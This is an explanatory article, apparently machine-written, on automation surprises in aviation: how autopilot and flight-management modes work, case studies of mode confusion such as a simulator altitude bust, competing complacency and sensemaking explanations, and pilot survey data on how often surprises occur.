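# Automation surprises in aviation: when pilots and flight systems hold different pictures of the flight

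## How an airliner flies itself, and what a mode is

An automation surprise occurs when a person notices that an automatic system is not behaving as expected. In aviation, the system is usually the set of computers that steers an airliner and sets its engine power. Often nothing has broken. The aircraft climbs, turns or slows as its settings require, but the crew thought the settings were different. Most of these mismatches cause only brief confusion, but a few have ended in a crash.

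Three questions that pilots ask about their equipment have come to stand for the problem: What is it doing now? Why did it do that? What will it do next? Earl Wiener (1989) reported them in *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*, after following crews at two US airlines for three years as they flew the Boeing 757, an early "glass cockpit" airliner, in which computer screens replace many of the dials. Crews were still asking these questions when the US Federal Aviation Administration sent a team to study how pilots and cockpit computers work together, which led to the FAA's *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996). Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, added a fourth from their own conversations with pilots: "How did I get into this mode?"

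Cockpit automation still brought benefits. Wiener's pilots were enthusiastic about flying the 757, though they had mixed feelings about its effect on workload and errors. In *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, Wiener wrote that the equipment worked "as advertised"; it cut physical work and added planning and monitoring. Newer airliners need two pilots where older ones needed three, as the cognitive scientist Donald Norman pointed out, and accident rates fell as automation spread. The FAA team found that automation had largely met its aims of lower workload, added capability and better fuel economy, and that highly automated airliners had a better safety record than the generation before. Automation doesn't account for all of that improvement, since the same team noted that ground proximity warnings, which arrived in the 1970s, greatly reduced the number of crashes in which crews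 flew a sound aircraft into terrain. Automation also made flying more precise, and Alaska Airlines was using computed guidance, both sideways and vertical, to fly approaches at Juneau.

### The parts, and who sets them

The autopilot moves the control surfaces, the hinged parts of the wings and tail that pitch the nose up or down and roll the aircraft into a turn. It follows commands from the flight director, which uses altitude, speed, heading and position to calculate the pitch and roll needed to reach the pilot's targets. The flight director also shows these commands as bars on the main flight display, so a pilot can follow them by hand instead, keeping the aircraft symbol on the bars. Because the bars appear whether or not the autopilot is engaged, pilots sometimes lose track of whether it is flying or they are, a common error according to the FAA's *Automated Flight Control*, a handbook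 chapter for pilots of smaller aircraft.

The autothrottle sets engine thrust and has modes of its own. An autopilot can raise or lower the nose to control either altitude or airspeed, but not both at once. Thrust has to control the other, and in an aircraft without an autothrottle, the pilot sets thrust by hand with the power lever.

Pilots give instructions in two places. For the short term, they use the mode control panel, a row of knobs and buttons. The pilot dials in a speed, heading, altitude or vertical speed (the rate of climb or descent) and presses a button to select the mode for reaching or holding it. For the long term, they use the flight management system (FMS), the computer that holds the route and performance data. Each pilot has a keyboard and small screen for it. The crew types in a route, with altitudes and speeds along the way, then hands over to the FMS by selecting lateral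 navigation (LNAV), vertical navigation (VNAV) or both on the mode control panel. Names vary by maker. Airbus calls the panel a flight control unit, and Fokker called it a flight mode panel.

Pilots check what the system is doing on the flight mode annunciator, a strip of short text labels that sits on the main flight display in most airliners. A typical annunciator has separate fields for thrust, roll and pitch, and shows active modes in green and armed modes in white. It names the modes but leaves out most of the targets, which appear in the windows of the mode control panel, on the map display and in the pages of the FMS. The panel can also mislead pilots. The FAA team found that on some types, a mode button lights up when a pilot presses it, whether or not the mode has engaged.

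### Modes, armed modes and what changes them

A mode is a setting of an automatic system that determines what the system controls, what target it aims for, and how it interprets the next input. In heading mode, one of the simplest, the autopilot turns to the heading shown in the window and holds it, ignoring any route in the flight management system (FMS), until someone intervenes or, according to the FAA, the aircraft runs out of fuel. *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008) reports a count by Boeing researchers of about 25 thrust, roll and pitch modes on a typical airliner. There are at least five ways just to change altitude, according to *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993), which reports studies of airline pilots.

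An armed mode is selected but does not take control until a condition is met. Suppose a controller tells a crew to fly a heading until they reach a radio course, then follow that course. The pilot engages heading mode and arms navigation mode. When the aircraft reaches the course, heading mode disengages and navigation mode becomes active automatically. This helps because busy people tend to forget to press a button several minutes later.

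Modes change for three reasons: pilot input, reaching a target (as in the course example), and reaching a protection limit, which is a boundary built in to keep the aircraft out of an unsafe condition. On the Boeing 737-300, for example, a pilot may select a vertical speed that the aircraft can't sustain. If the airspeed then leaves its permitted range, the autopilot switches from vertical speed mode to level change mode, which gives priority to airspeed, and the rate of climb or descent can change greatly.

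An uncommanded mode change is one that the system makes with no pilot input immediately before it, whether a target or a limit triggered it. Some are easy to overlook. For example, if the speed error grows too large while a Boeing aircraft is following a programmed descent path, one label changes from VNAV PTH to VNAV SPD. The aircraft then no longer holds the path and will probably miss the next altitude or speed restriction on it.

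### One ordinary climb

A Boeing 737 MAX is flying level at 10,000 feet with the autopilot and autothrottle on when a controller clears it to climb to 15,000 feet. The crew uses level change mode, following the procedure in the *737 MAX Flight Crew Operations Manual*. In the labels below, MCP SPD means the speed in the mode control panel's window, and N1 is the rotation speed of the engine fan, a measure of thrust. The labels omit the roll field because it doesn't change.

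| Moment | What the pilot does | What the system does | Thrust label | Pitch label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level at 10,000 feet | Monitors | Engines hold the selected speed; the nose holds altitude | MCP SPD | ALT HOLD |
| New clearance | Turns the altitude knob to 15,000 | Stays level; arms vertical speed mode | MCP SPD | ALT HOLD, with V/S armed |
| Start of climb | Presses the level change button, checks the labels and the selected speed | Engines go to the climb limit; the nose holds speed | N1 | MCP SPD |
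| Nearing 15,000 feet | Monitors | Flattens the climb; engines go back to holding speed | MCP SPD | ALT ACQ |
| Level at 15,000 feet | Monitors | The nose holds altitude | MCP SPD | ALT HOLD |

ALT ACQ, short for altitude acquire, is the brief mode that takes the aircraft from climb to level flight. Other manufacturers call it altitude capture. The autothrottle returns to speed control at this point, according to *Auto Flight*, a set of unsigned notes on the 737.

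After the pilot pressed the level change button, the autopilot changed pitch mode twice without further input from the pilot, and the thrust mode changed as well. The annunciator showed MCP SPD the whole time, but not always in the same column. In level flight, it appears in the thrust column, which means the engines control speed. In the climb, it appears in the pitch column, which means the engines stay at a fixed setting and the autopilot controls speed by raising or lowering the nose. A pilot who reads the label but not the column can easily get this backwards.

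With VNAV, the aircraft would have leveled off at the altitude in the panel window or at any altitude restriction in the FMS, whichever it reached first. The *737 MAX Flight Crew Operations Manual* gives the label as VNAV ALT when the aircraft levels off at the panel's altitude and VNAV PTH when it levels off at the computer's. Some pilots wrongly assume that VNAV always takes its altitudes from the flight plan, according to Boeing research that Rosenkrans cited.

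### The same knob in different modes

The effect of turning the altitude knob depends on the active mode. During the main part of the climb above, it does little more than change the selected altitude. When the 737 MAX is holding the altitude in the window, turning the knob also arms vertical speed mode. If the pilot selects a new altitude while ALT ACQ is active, the autopilot abandons the level-off, switches to vertical speed mode and maintains the rate of climb it has at that moment.

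How much this matters depends on where the new altitude lies. In the autopilot that the computer scientist John Rushby analysed, the selected altitude limits a climb only if it is above the aircraft. If a system combined the two rules, and a pilot passing 14,700 feet in the capture phase was told to "maintain 14,000" and dialled it in, the aircraft would keep climbing because the selected altitude would now be below it. The FAA similarly warns pilots of smaller aircraft that changes during capture usually cancel it, and that the aircraft may continue past the selected altitude. In the system described in Garmin's *Selected Altitude Capture Mode (ALTS)* (2026), however, changing the selected altitude during capture puts the autopilot into a mode that holds the nose at a constant angle, with capture armed again for the new altitude.

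Sarter and Woods counted at least three ways to enter an Airbus mode called open descent. In this mode the engines go to idle, the autopilot controls speed by raising or lowering the nose, and it does not follow any programmed altitude restrictions. The deliberate way to enter it is to select a lower altitude and pull the altitude knob. Pulling the speed knob also does it if the aircraft is in a mode called expedite. Selecting a lower altitude is enough by itself when the aircraft is within about 200 feet of its previous target, because it is then in the capture phase.

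Displays can have the same fault. Sarter and Woods described a cockpit in which pilots enter either a vertical speed or a flight path angle through a single window, and a separate indication shows which is in force. In that window, a descent of 2,500 feet per minute looks almost the same as a descent angle of 2.5 degrees, but at 150 knots a 2.5-degree descent is only about 660 feet per minute.

Some knobs have two functions. *Intervention Strategies for the Management of Human Error* (Wiener, 1993) reprints a report from a pilot whose aircraft was following the radio beam to a runway at Atlanta. The captain turned the heading knob to preset a heading in case they had to abandon the landing, but he also pushed it in very slightly, which selected heading hold. The annunciator changed from LOC TRK (tracking the beam) to HDG HLD (heading hold), neither pilot noticed, and the aircraft drifted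 toward the approach course of the parallel runway.

### Four terms

A mental model is a person's working understanding of how a system behaves, used to predict what it will do next. Pilots build theirs in training and on the job by watching how the automation responds to their inputs and to outside disturbances (Palmer, 1999, *Murphi busts an altitude*).

A mode error is an action that would be right in one mode but is taken while the system is in another. The slide *Palmer's Kill the Capture Event* gives a nearly pure example, from an MD-80 nearing the top of a climb. The pilot wanted a gentler level-off, checked the mode on the annunciator, and reached for the wheel that sets vertical speed. Before the pilot touched it, the autopilot switched by itself from its climb mode to altitude capture. In that mode, touching the wheel cleared the altitude target, and the aircraft climbed past that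 altitude.

Mode awareness means knowing which modes are active, what they will do, and what will change them, so reading the labels is not enough. In the MD-80, the pilot also had to expect that capture was about to begin and know what the wheel would do once it began.

An automation surprise is the moment when the crew notices that the aircraft isn't doing what they expected, which can come well after the error or unseen mode change that caused it. Woods and Sarter found that crews mostly notice from the aircraft's behavior, such as when it flies through the altitude where it should level off or fails to start descending, and seldom from the displays. By then they have less time to correct the problem. This is when pilots ask Wiener's three questions, and the annunciator helps with some more than others. Its green labels show what the system is doing now, and its white labels show part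 of what it will do next. No label shows why the system did what it just did, so the pilot has only a mental model to go on.

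## What counts as an automation surprise, and rival explanations of it

Researchers differ on when an automation surprise occurs. Palmer used the term whenever automation behaves differently from what its operator expects, even if the operator has not noticed yet. Woods and Sarter require the crew to be surprised by something the system did or failed to do, so a crew that held a wrong belief all the way to the ground would not have had an automation surprise. The difference matters when counting surprises, because pilots cannot report a mismatch they never noticed. A survey of pilots can therefore only pick up surprises in Woods and Sarter's sense.

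According to Woods and Sarter, an automation surprise is preceded by a gap between what the crew expects the automation to do and what its settings will make it do. An explanation of automation surprises has to cover both how this gap arises and why it persists.

### From word processors to autopilots

Psychologists first studied mode errors in office software. In *The prevention of mode errors through sensory feedback*, Sellen, Kurtenbach and Buxton (1992) had people edit text in a program with an insert mode and a command mode. They counted an error each time someone tried to move around the document in insert mode or type text in command mode. Norman's 1983 paper *Design rules based on analyses of human error* covered slips, a wider class of errors in which the intention is right but the result doesn't match it. His remedy for mode errors was better feedback, which *Well-known User-Interface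 Design Rules* summarizes as letting users see clearly what state the system is in and what their options are.

Sarter and Woods argued that the old idea of mode error was too narrow for a cockpit. In a simple text editor, the wrong mode matters only when the user does something, and the result usually shows at once. A pilot can get into trouble by doing nothing, because the flight system can carry out a long series of actions after one instruction and can change its own mode along the way. A wrong setting may also have no visible effect for a long time. Either of the two pilots can change a setting without the other's agreement, so each may remember only part of what the two of them have told the system to do.

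Degani, Kirlik and Shafto (1995), in *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, pointed out that each subsystem of a complex machine has its own mode, and that the state of the whole machine is the combination of these modes. They traced mode problems to failures in any part of mode awareness, from identifying the current mode to predicting the effects of the next change.

### Three conditions

In 1993 Sarter and Woods attributed the loss of mode awareness to pilots' faulty mental models and to displays that reveal too little. Their evidence came from problems airline pilots described, observations of pilots training for glass-cockpit aircraft, and a simulator experiment. In 1997, with Charles Billings, they added the system's ability to act on its own. In this fuller account, which Woods and Sarter restated in 1998, surprises are most likely when the system acts without an immediately preceding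 command, the user's mental model has gaps, and the system gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

The combination matters because a recent command, a complete mental model or a noticeable display can each normally make up for the lack of the other two. A pilot who has just pressed a button has a reason to check the annunciator, but an uncommanded mode change gives no such prompt. A pilot with a complete mental model would expect the change and check anyway. A display that caught the eye would alert even a pilot whose mental model didn't include the change. Without any of these, the pilot doesn't notice the mismatch until the aircraft does something unexpected.

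Gaps in pilots' mental models are common. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked 202 airline pilots to explain five automation surprises. The share of complete and correct answers ranged from 19% to 86%, depending on the event.

The account is about likelihood, though, and a surprise can occur without all three conditions. Woods and Sarter also count the pilot's own wrong inputs among the triggers. The captain at Atlanta, for example, created the mismatch by pushing the heading knob while turning it, with no contribution from the autopilot. The conditions are also matters of degree, and without a measure for each, it is easier to find a case that illustrates the account than one that refutes it.

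Woods and Sarter explained automation surprises as failures of coordination between a person and a machine that work as a team. They offered this as an alternative to two popular explanations. Designers who heard about a surprise tended to answer that the equipment had performed as designed, which left human error as the cause. Others blamed over-automation. Woods and Sarter thought both explanations wrongly treated the person and the machine as separate components, one of which must have failed.

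### Too little feedback, not too much automation

In *The "Problem" of Automation*, the classic argument against blaming over-automation, Norman (1989) argued that automatic equipment works well under normal conditions but gives the people supervising it almost no ongoing feedback about what it is doing. When something happens that the equipment can't handle, they have to take over without knowing how the problem developed. Norman described the automation of the time as having an intermediate level of intelligence. It could take over people's work, but it could not handle every abnormality or provide the running commentary that a human colleague would. He thought that making it either simpler or more intelligent would help.

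One of Norman's cases is a fuel leak on a three-engined airliner, which its captain described to NASA's voluntary reporting system. The second officer was feeding all three engines from tank 2 when he saw the level in tank 3 falling and mentioned it. The captain sent him to look at the wing, and meanwhile noticed that the control wheel was off-centre. When the first officer disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft tended to roll. Fuel was pouring from the wing, and the autopilot had been correcting for the lost weight without alerting the crew. Norman asked his readers to imagine that the first officer had been flying by hand instead. A human pilot would probably have remarked on having to correct more and more, and the crew would have looked for the cause much sooner.

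For contrast, Norman described an accident that did not involve automation. In 1979 the captain of a commuter aircraft became incapacitated on the approach to an airport on Cape Cod and stopped answering the first officer's calls. This captain hardly ever answered anyway, so the first officer did not realise what had happened, and the aircraft crashed. Norman reasoned that automation itself cannot be the cause if a silent human partner can do the same harm as a silent machine.

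Norman argued by example, and his case is helped by making the imagined first officer attentive and talkative. He also required more of "feedback" than that the information be available. All three crew members could have seen the tilted wheel, and Norman conceded that the information was technically available. When he took part in an informal restaging of the leak in a Boeing 727 simulator, the second officer again missed the wheel, despite having read the report of the original incident. Norman wanted feedback that a busy person would notice without being nagged, and he admitted that nobody yet knew how to provide it. He gave single-threshold alarms as an example of what to avoid. He thought designers understandably leave feedback out because the device does its job without it, so the design looks finished.

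### Two pictures that part early

A gap can stay invisible for some time even if the user is paying attention. *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions* (Bredereke and Lankenau, 2004) shows this with an invented machine that takes two inputs, a and b, and responds with x, y or z. The two tables below reproduce the behavior in that example. Each cell gives the response, then the next mode.

| Machine's mode | Input a | Input b |
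|---|---|---|
| 1 | x, go to 2 | not used |
| 2 | y, go to 3 | y, go to 4 |
| 3 | z, go to 1 | not used |
| 4 | z, go to 3 | not used |

| Mode in the user's mental model | Input a | Input b |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x, go to 2 | not used |
| 2 | y, go to 3 | y, go to 3 |
| 3 | z, go to 1 | not used |

The user's model has no mode 4, and in it, b does the same thing as a. Someone who only uses a will see x, y, z, x and so on, as expected, and will have no reason to doubt the model. But the sequence a, b, a, a gives a result the model doesn't predict.

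| Input | Machine's response | User expects | Machine's mode afterwards | Mode the user believes in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | x | x | 2 | 2 |
| b | y | y | 4 | 3 |
| a | z | z | 3 | 1 |
| a | z | x | 1 | 2 |

The two pictures diverge at the second input. The response is y in either case, so the user can't notice the difference, and the next response, z, also fits the user's wrong belief. The user is surprised only at the fourth input. If they then ask what went wrong, they will probably suspect their last action, which was harmless.

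Bredereke and Lankenau turned this into a strict condition. A machine will not surprise its user if it never does anything the user's mental model rules out and never fails to do anything the model requires. The model can be far simpler than the machine. Someone who has just dialled a number expects either a ringing tone or an engaged tone and needn't know which. The telephone would break the condition only if it did something else, such as starting to ring itself.

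Bredereke and Lankenau compare the user's mental model with the machine's behaviour *as the user perceives it*, so a missed signal can cause a mismatch just as a wrong belief can. Their causes of mode confusion therefore include more than ignorance. A user may have learned the machine wrongly, may have left out a detail that turns out to matter for safety, may hear a signal without taking it in, or may lose track of a model that was correct. To apply the definition, an analyst has to write down the user's mental model, which Bredereke and Lankenau admit is notoriously difficult because people learn, forget, and recall only the knowledge they think the task needs.

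### "Oops, it didn't arm"

Everett Palmer's 1995 case study has the same structure but involves a real crew. It describes one of five altitude deviations that researchers observed when 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators for a NASA study. This is the deviation in which a pilot touched the vertical speed wheel and the aircraft climbed past its cleared altitude. *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions* (Rushby, Crow and Palmer, 1999) gives the sequence of events almost to the tenth of a second. The crew had abandoned a landing, levelled off at 2,100 feet, and received clearance to climb to 5,000.

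| Moment | Event | Autopilot | Pilot's presumed picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving 2,100 feet | Captain sets 5,000 in the altitude window and selects a climb of about 2,000 feet per minute | Climbing, capture armed | Climbing, will stop at 5,000 |
| Passing 4,000 feet | Captain presses the button for a climb at constant airspeed | Climbing, capture armed | Climbing, will stop at 5,000 |
| 3 seconds later | Autopilot switches to altitude capture, and the window for armed modes goes blank | Capturing, nothing armed | Climbing, will stop at 5,000 |
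| 0.1 seconds later | Captain turns the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute | Climbing without limit | Climbing, will stop at 5,000 |
| Passing 5,000 feet | Captain says: "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." | Climbing without limit | Should be levelling off |

The captain pressed the altitude hold button and switched off the autothrottle, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet with an altitude warning sounding.

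Rushby and colleagues reconstructed the pilot's column from what a pilot might plausibly believe. In this model, the pitch mode governs how the aircraft climbs, and the armed capture governs whether the climb has a limit. Once armed, the capture stays in force until the aircraft reaches its altitude or the pilot cancels it. The model works most of the time, because before the last few hundred feet of a climb, changing the pitch mode or turning the wheel only changes how the aircraft gets to its altitude. The pilot may also know about the altitude capture mode and regard it as the way the autopilot carries out the armed instruction. If so, the pilot's picture is still correct at three seconds, since the aircraft is going to level off at 5,000 feet. It becomes false a tenth of a second later, when turning the wheel cancels the capture.

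At 4,000 feet per minute, the rest of the climb to 5,000 feet takes a little over ten seconds, during which the captain was mistaken but not yet surprised. His remark when the surprise came was also wrong, because the capture had armed and become active before he cancelled it himself. But a pilot who doesn't know that the wheel can cancel a capture, and who sees the aircraft fly through its target altitude, can hardly conclude anything except that the capture never armed.

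All three of Woods and Sarter's conditions are present. The autopilot changed mode by itself, the presumed mental model lacked a rule, and the feedback was poor. According to *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002), the only warning of the vulnerable state is that the window for armed modes goes blank, so the pilot has to notice that something is missing. Knowing the rule would not by itself have stopped the captain, since nobody can read a label and react to it in a tenth of a second, but it might have made him check the window afterwards. An explicit indication that the climb had no upper limit would have given him most of those ten seconds to act.

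Rushby said he did not know whether his simplified description of the autopilot matched the real DC-9 or MD-88 equipment. He was interested in designs that invite error. In a passage that Bredereke and Lankenau quote, he argued that most reported surprises come from automation so badly designed that no plausible mental model could represent it accurately, rather than from one operator's peculiar belief. Rushby and colleagues gave the pilot's and the autopilot's pictures to a model checker, a program that tries every possible sequence of events. It found the captain's surprise in a fraction of a second, then found new surprises in two successive attempts to fix the design.

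### Did he just not look?

The blank window was visible for over ten seconds, so a simpler explanation may be that the pilots didn't check it. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviews experiments on people who check automatic systems too little. Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for people's attention. Automation bias is a related habit of relying on the system's output instead of looking for information oneself.

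De Boer and Dekker (2017) criticize this theory in *Models of Automation Surprise*, but they also describe how its parts fit together. In this theory, people who trust a system that seems to work pay less attention to it and lose track of the situation. They grow more careless as long as nothing goes wrong, but a single failure can then reduce their trust considerably. The captain in Palmer's case fits this account fairly well. Within a few seconds he had called for the slats to be retracted, changed the pitch mode and reached for a wheel, and he was relying on a function that pilots see work on flight after flight.

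*Sensemaking following surprise in the cockpit* (Rankin, Woltjer and Field, 2016) explains surprise in terms of expectation instead of trust. People understand events through a frame, a working explanation that connects what they have seen and guides what they look for next. A farmer, a sailor and a meteorologist will look for different signs in the same sky. On this view, the captain believed that the capture was armed, so he had no particular reason to check the window and was not neglecting it. He was surprised when an observation no longer fitted his frame, and he had to repair the frame or find another. People can also explain away an observation that doesn't fit and keep the old frame, which is one reason gaps between the pilot's picture of the flight and the system's can last.

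The captain's "it didn't arm" was a new frame, made up on the spot. It was false but still led him to the right button. This fits the sensemaking account, in which people look for an explanation plausible enough to act on and seldom fully understand the system. But the evidence for this account is limited. Rankin and colleagues collected 48 cases by interviewing 20 pilots, 14 of them instructors or examiners, and they treat the stories as approximate. Such interviews can show what re-framing is like for a pilot, but not that a wrong frame, rather than a lack of checking, caused a given surprise.

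### The charge that complacency explains nothing

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, had already criticized the concept of complacency as a folk model. They argued that it replaces one label with another without breaking the idea down into anything measurable, that no observation can prove it false, and that people stretch it to cover situations it was never meant for. In Palmer's case, for example, someone might say that the captain missed the blank window because he was complacent. If the only evidence of his complacency is that he missed the window, the word just renames what happened. Dekker and Hollnagel wanted researchers to rely less on inferred states of mind and to study the characteristics of people's performance.

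In 2008, Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens defended trust in automation and two similar concepts, mental workload and situation awareness (roughly, a person's grasp of what is going on). They argued that researchers measure these through behaviour, physiology and ratings, and can tell them apart from how well the person performs. The finding about competing tasks is also a reply of sorts, because that part of the theory would have been in doubt if people with nothing else to do had monitored just as badly. When Dekker later criticised situation awareness, *Broken components versus broken systems* answered that he had tacitly assumed one version of the idea, in which awareness is a component that breaks. The paper argues that situation awareness is lost by systems rather than by people.

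The objection that "complacency" only renames what happened seems fair when investigators infer complacency from the accident itself. It is weaker when experimenters record where people look before anything goes wrong. But even experimenters need a standard for how often people should look before they can say that someone looked too seldom. Parasuraman and Manzey assume some such standard of optimal attention. That standard is hard to define for a pilot dividing attention between the radio, the other pilot and several displays, and looking rarely at a function that almost never fails may be sensible.

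### What each account predicts

If complacency is the main cause of automation surprises, pilots should monitor worst when they are busy and the automation has long worked without trouble, and they should trust it less after a surprise. De Boer and Dekker add that an alert or a colleague should usually reveal the problem, and that too much trust should rank high among the causes. From the sensemaking account, they predict that trust need not fall, that pilots should mostly notice the mismatch themselves, and that missing knowledge should matter more than excess trust. Their survey of 200 airline pilots favoured sensemaking on all three points. However, the test based on how pilots discover the problem looks weak whatever the data. De Boer and Dekker inferred from the complacency theory that complacent pilots would need an alert or a colleague, but even a very complacent pilot could notice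 a problem unaided, for example by seeing the altimeter pass 5,000 feet.

Norman's thesis and the three-condition account both predict that people should notice mode changes sooner if displays show present and coming modes better, even if the automation stays the same. This can be tested without inferring what pilots are thinking. If complacency is the main cause, a better display will help less, because it only helps if someone looks at it. The sensemaking account puts more weight on preparation. It predicts that pilots should cope better after practising with ambiguous and conflicting information, and worse when a familiar problem occurs in an unfamiliar setting.

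The individual and sensemaking accounts are probably less opposed than Dekker (2019) suggests in *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century*, which describes them as fundamentally divergent. Parasuraman and Manzey focus mostly on whether a person looks, and Rankin and colleagues on what the person makes of something that doesn't fit. A pilot can fail at both within the same minute. Norman's old argument doesn't belong wholly to either account. In a later essay on automated cars, Norman explained it by saying that people supervising automation that mostly works "would learn complacency". Poor feedback would encourage this complacency, because people stop consulting a display that rarely shows them anything useful.

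### Can an autopilot share a picture?

If crew and automation are a team, as Woods and Sarter hold, they presumably need some shared picture. In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, Gary Klein, David Woods and colleagues (2004) considered what a machine would have to do to count as a team member. Human partners agree to work together, keep their assumptions about the task aligned, and repair misunderstandings as they arise. For a machine to join in, people must be able to see its status and what it is about to do (observability) and redirect it as circumstances change (directability). The machine must also detect signs of what the people are doing and intend to do.

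A similar condition appears in work on meaningful human control, the idea that people should keep enough control over automated systems to remain responsible for what those systems do. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022) requires that humans and AI systems have mutually compatible representations of each other and of their situation. Compatible representations need not be identical. Bredereke and Lankenau's condition defines compatibility exactly in one direction: the person's picture may leave out almost everything, provided that the machine does nothing the picture rules out.

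It is much less clear what the condition would mean in the other direction, for an autopilot. The autopilot in Palmer's case held an active mode, sometimes an armed one, a target altitude and a measured altitude. It held no information about the captain. An engineer can compare its state with the captain's belief and say whether they agree, as the table above does, but that comparison is made from outside. In that sense "shared representation" adds little to the older idea of mode awareness, since only the pilot has a picture of the other that could be right or wrong.

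Pilots sometimes act as if the automation understood their intentions. In their simulator study, Sarter and Woods saw some pilots enter a new target without activating a mode that would act on it, then wonder why the aircraft did not respond. A human colleague given a new altitude would understand that the captain wanted to go there. Similarly, Norman's imagined first officer speaks up because he has some idea of what the captain knows and would want to hear.

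A machine can do a little better than this without human understanding. Bredereke and Lankenau worked with Rolland, a robotic wheelchair that steers around obstacles. The chair switches to obstacle avoidance without a command, and the user will probably not notice and will keep holding the joystick in the same position. Under an earlier interpretation of that position, the chair would set off on a new heading once it had passed the obstacle. The designers therefore made it treat an unchanged joystick as a request to return to the original heading. Rolland has no beliefs about its user, but its program contains an assumption about what the user still thinks is happening, and it acts on that assumption. By this modest standard, a machine can hold its half of a shared picture, though the autopilot in Palmer's simulator did not.

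Observability and directability are useful partly because using them requires no assumption about what a machine understands. The autopilot in Palmer's case was hard to observe, since the lasting sign of trouble was an empty window, but it was very easy to direct. One touch of the wheel removed the climb's limit, and one press of the hold button a few seconds later stopped the climb.

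## How often surprises happen: pilot surveys, incident reports and official reviews

Researchers watched Palmer's captain make his mistake in a simulator, but on ordinary flights there is seldom anyone to record the moment when a crew's understanding of the flight stops matching what the autopilot is doing. Estimates of how often this happens therefore depend on what pilots remember, what they choose to report, and what investigators write after something has gone badly wrong. The most direct estimate is about three surprises per pilot per year.

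### Are pilots still surprised?

In 1986 and 1987, Wiener asked volunteer 757 pilots whether they agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them. Among those with more than a year on the aircraft, about 55% agreed. About 20% agreed that the FMS still had modes and features they did not understand. Sarter and Woods (1992) put the same two statements to 737-300 pilots at one airline. About two thirds agreed with the first statement and 45% with the second. Hutchins (1999) repeated part of Wiener's survey and got broadly similar results.

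In Sarter and Woods's survey, less experienced pilots were more likely to report problems. Of those with less than 1,200 hours on the 737-300, 79% said it still surprised them, compared with fewer than half of those with more hours. Of the 104 pilots who had never flown another glass-cockpit aircraft, 54% said there were modes they did not understand, compared with 11% of the 19 who had.

These percentages don't measure how often surprises happen, because a pilot who was surprised once and a pilot who is surprised every week can both agree with the statement. Sarter and Woods also received only 135 replies to 887 questionnaires, and pilots with a memorable surprise to report may have been more likely to reply.

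Sarter and Woods mainly wanted pilots' stories, and vertical navigation (VNAV) produced the most. In 38 reports, pilots could not follow how VNAV calculated its path, found its actions abrupt, or waited for a descent that didn't start. One crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but a controller told them to level off at 29,000, and they did not change the cruise altitude in the computer. The aircraft did not descend when it reached the displayed descent point. By the time the pilots had worked out why and started the descent themselves, the speed had fallen from 280 to 190 knots. The computer then commanded a descent of 6,000 feet per minute to regain its path, which triggered an alert at air traffic control and took the aircraft to its maximum speed.

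Another 28 reports concerned uncommanded mode changes, mostly from vertical speed mode to level change mode, and 54 concerned the computer rejecting what pilots typed. The airline had three slightly different versions of the FMS software, which required different formats for altitude restrictions, and the message "Invalid Entry" did not help pilots find the right format. Some of these cases contributed to altitude violations. A pilot who reads "Invalid Entry" knows that the computer has not accepted the instruction, so the pilot's and computer's pictures of the flight have not diverged as they did for Palmer's captain, but a count of surprises can include both kinds of case.

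All of this evidence came from early glass cockpits with a similar design philosophy. Researchers expected a different design to change both the number and the kind of problems, so they then collected accounts of surprises from pilots of the Airbus A320, whose automation has more autonomy and authority. If the researchers were right, no single rate of surprises will hold for every aircraft or decade.

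Pilots new to an aircraft type still had trouble two decades later. In a 2011 Boeing survey of airline pilots worldwide, 61% reported several difficulties completing tasks with the flight management system during their first six months on their current aircraft, and only 25% said their training had prepared them adequately. Most (62%) needed between three and twelve months of airline flying to feel comfortable with the system. Automation surprises were among the topics that pilots wanted training to cover better. The survey appears in the 2013 report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group, a joint group of regulators, manufacturers, airlines, pilots' unions and researchers.

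### About three a year

The estimate of three surprises a year comes from *Automation surprise* (de Boer and Hurts, 2017), a survey of 200 Dutch airline pilots. De Boer and Hurts chose a survey because most earlier studies had taken place in laboratories. They recruited pilots through the Dutch pilots' association, pilots' websites and preflight briefings. Half the pilots had flown more than 7,500 hours. The questionnaire asked them about the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?"

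Fewer than 10% of the surprises led to an undesired aircraft state, such as a wrong altitude, speed or configuration, and only one damaged the aircraft. De Boer and Hurts estimated that a pilot has a surprise serious enough to report once every one to three years. Surprises were more common among pilots with less flying experience, in more complex flight control modes, and during duty periods longer than eight hours.

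The pilots flew a median of 28 flights a month, or roughly 340 a year. Three surprises a year therefore means about one in every 110 flights for a given pilot, and an undesired aircraft state occurs on no more than about one in 1,100. The rate per flight may be higher, since an airliner has two pilots. If an event usually surprises only one of them, at least one pilot is surprised on nearly one flight in 55.

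Many of these surprises are slight. One pilot described programming a new approach while already flying one. In LNAV, the aircraft may then turn back toward the point where the approach begins. The pilot knew why it did this and was surprised for only a fraction of a second. Pilots probably forget many events like this within weeks, which would make the estimate of three a year too low. They are less likely to forget an event that took the aircraft off its path, so the true share of surprises with consequences may be well under 10%. But the pilots were volunteers, and those who had been surprised more often may have been keener to take part.

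### What the Dutch answers show about complacency

*Models of Automation Surprise* draws on this same survey, and its three results in favour of sensemaking differ a good deal in strength.

Of the 176 pilots who answered a question about how the surprise was discovered, 89% said they had noticed it themselves, 7% said an alerting system had warned them, and 5% said the other pilot had told them. This result was almost inevitable, because a pilot who has exclaimed "What is it doing now?" has already noticed the surprise. The survey leaves out mismatches that nobody noticed, which are the cases where poor monitoring would have done the most to keep the crew unaware.

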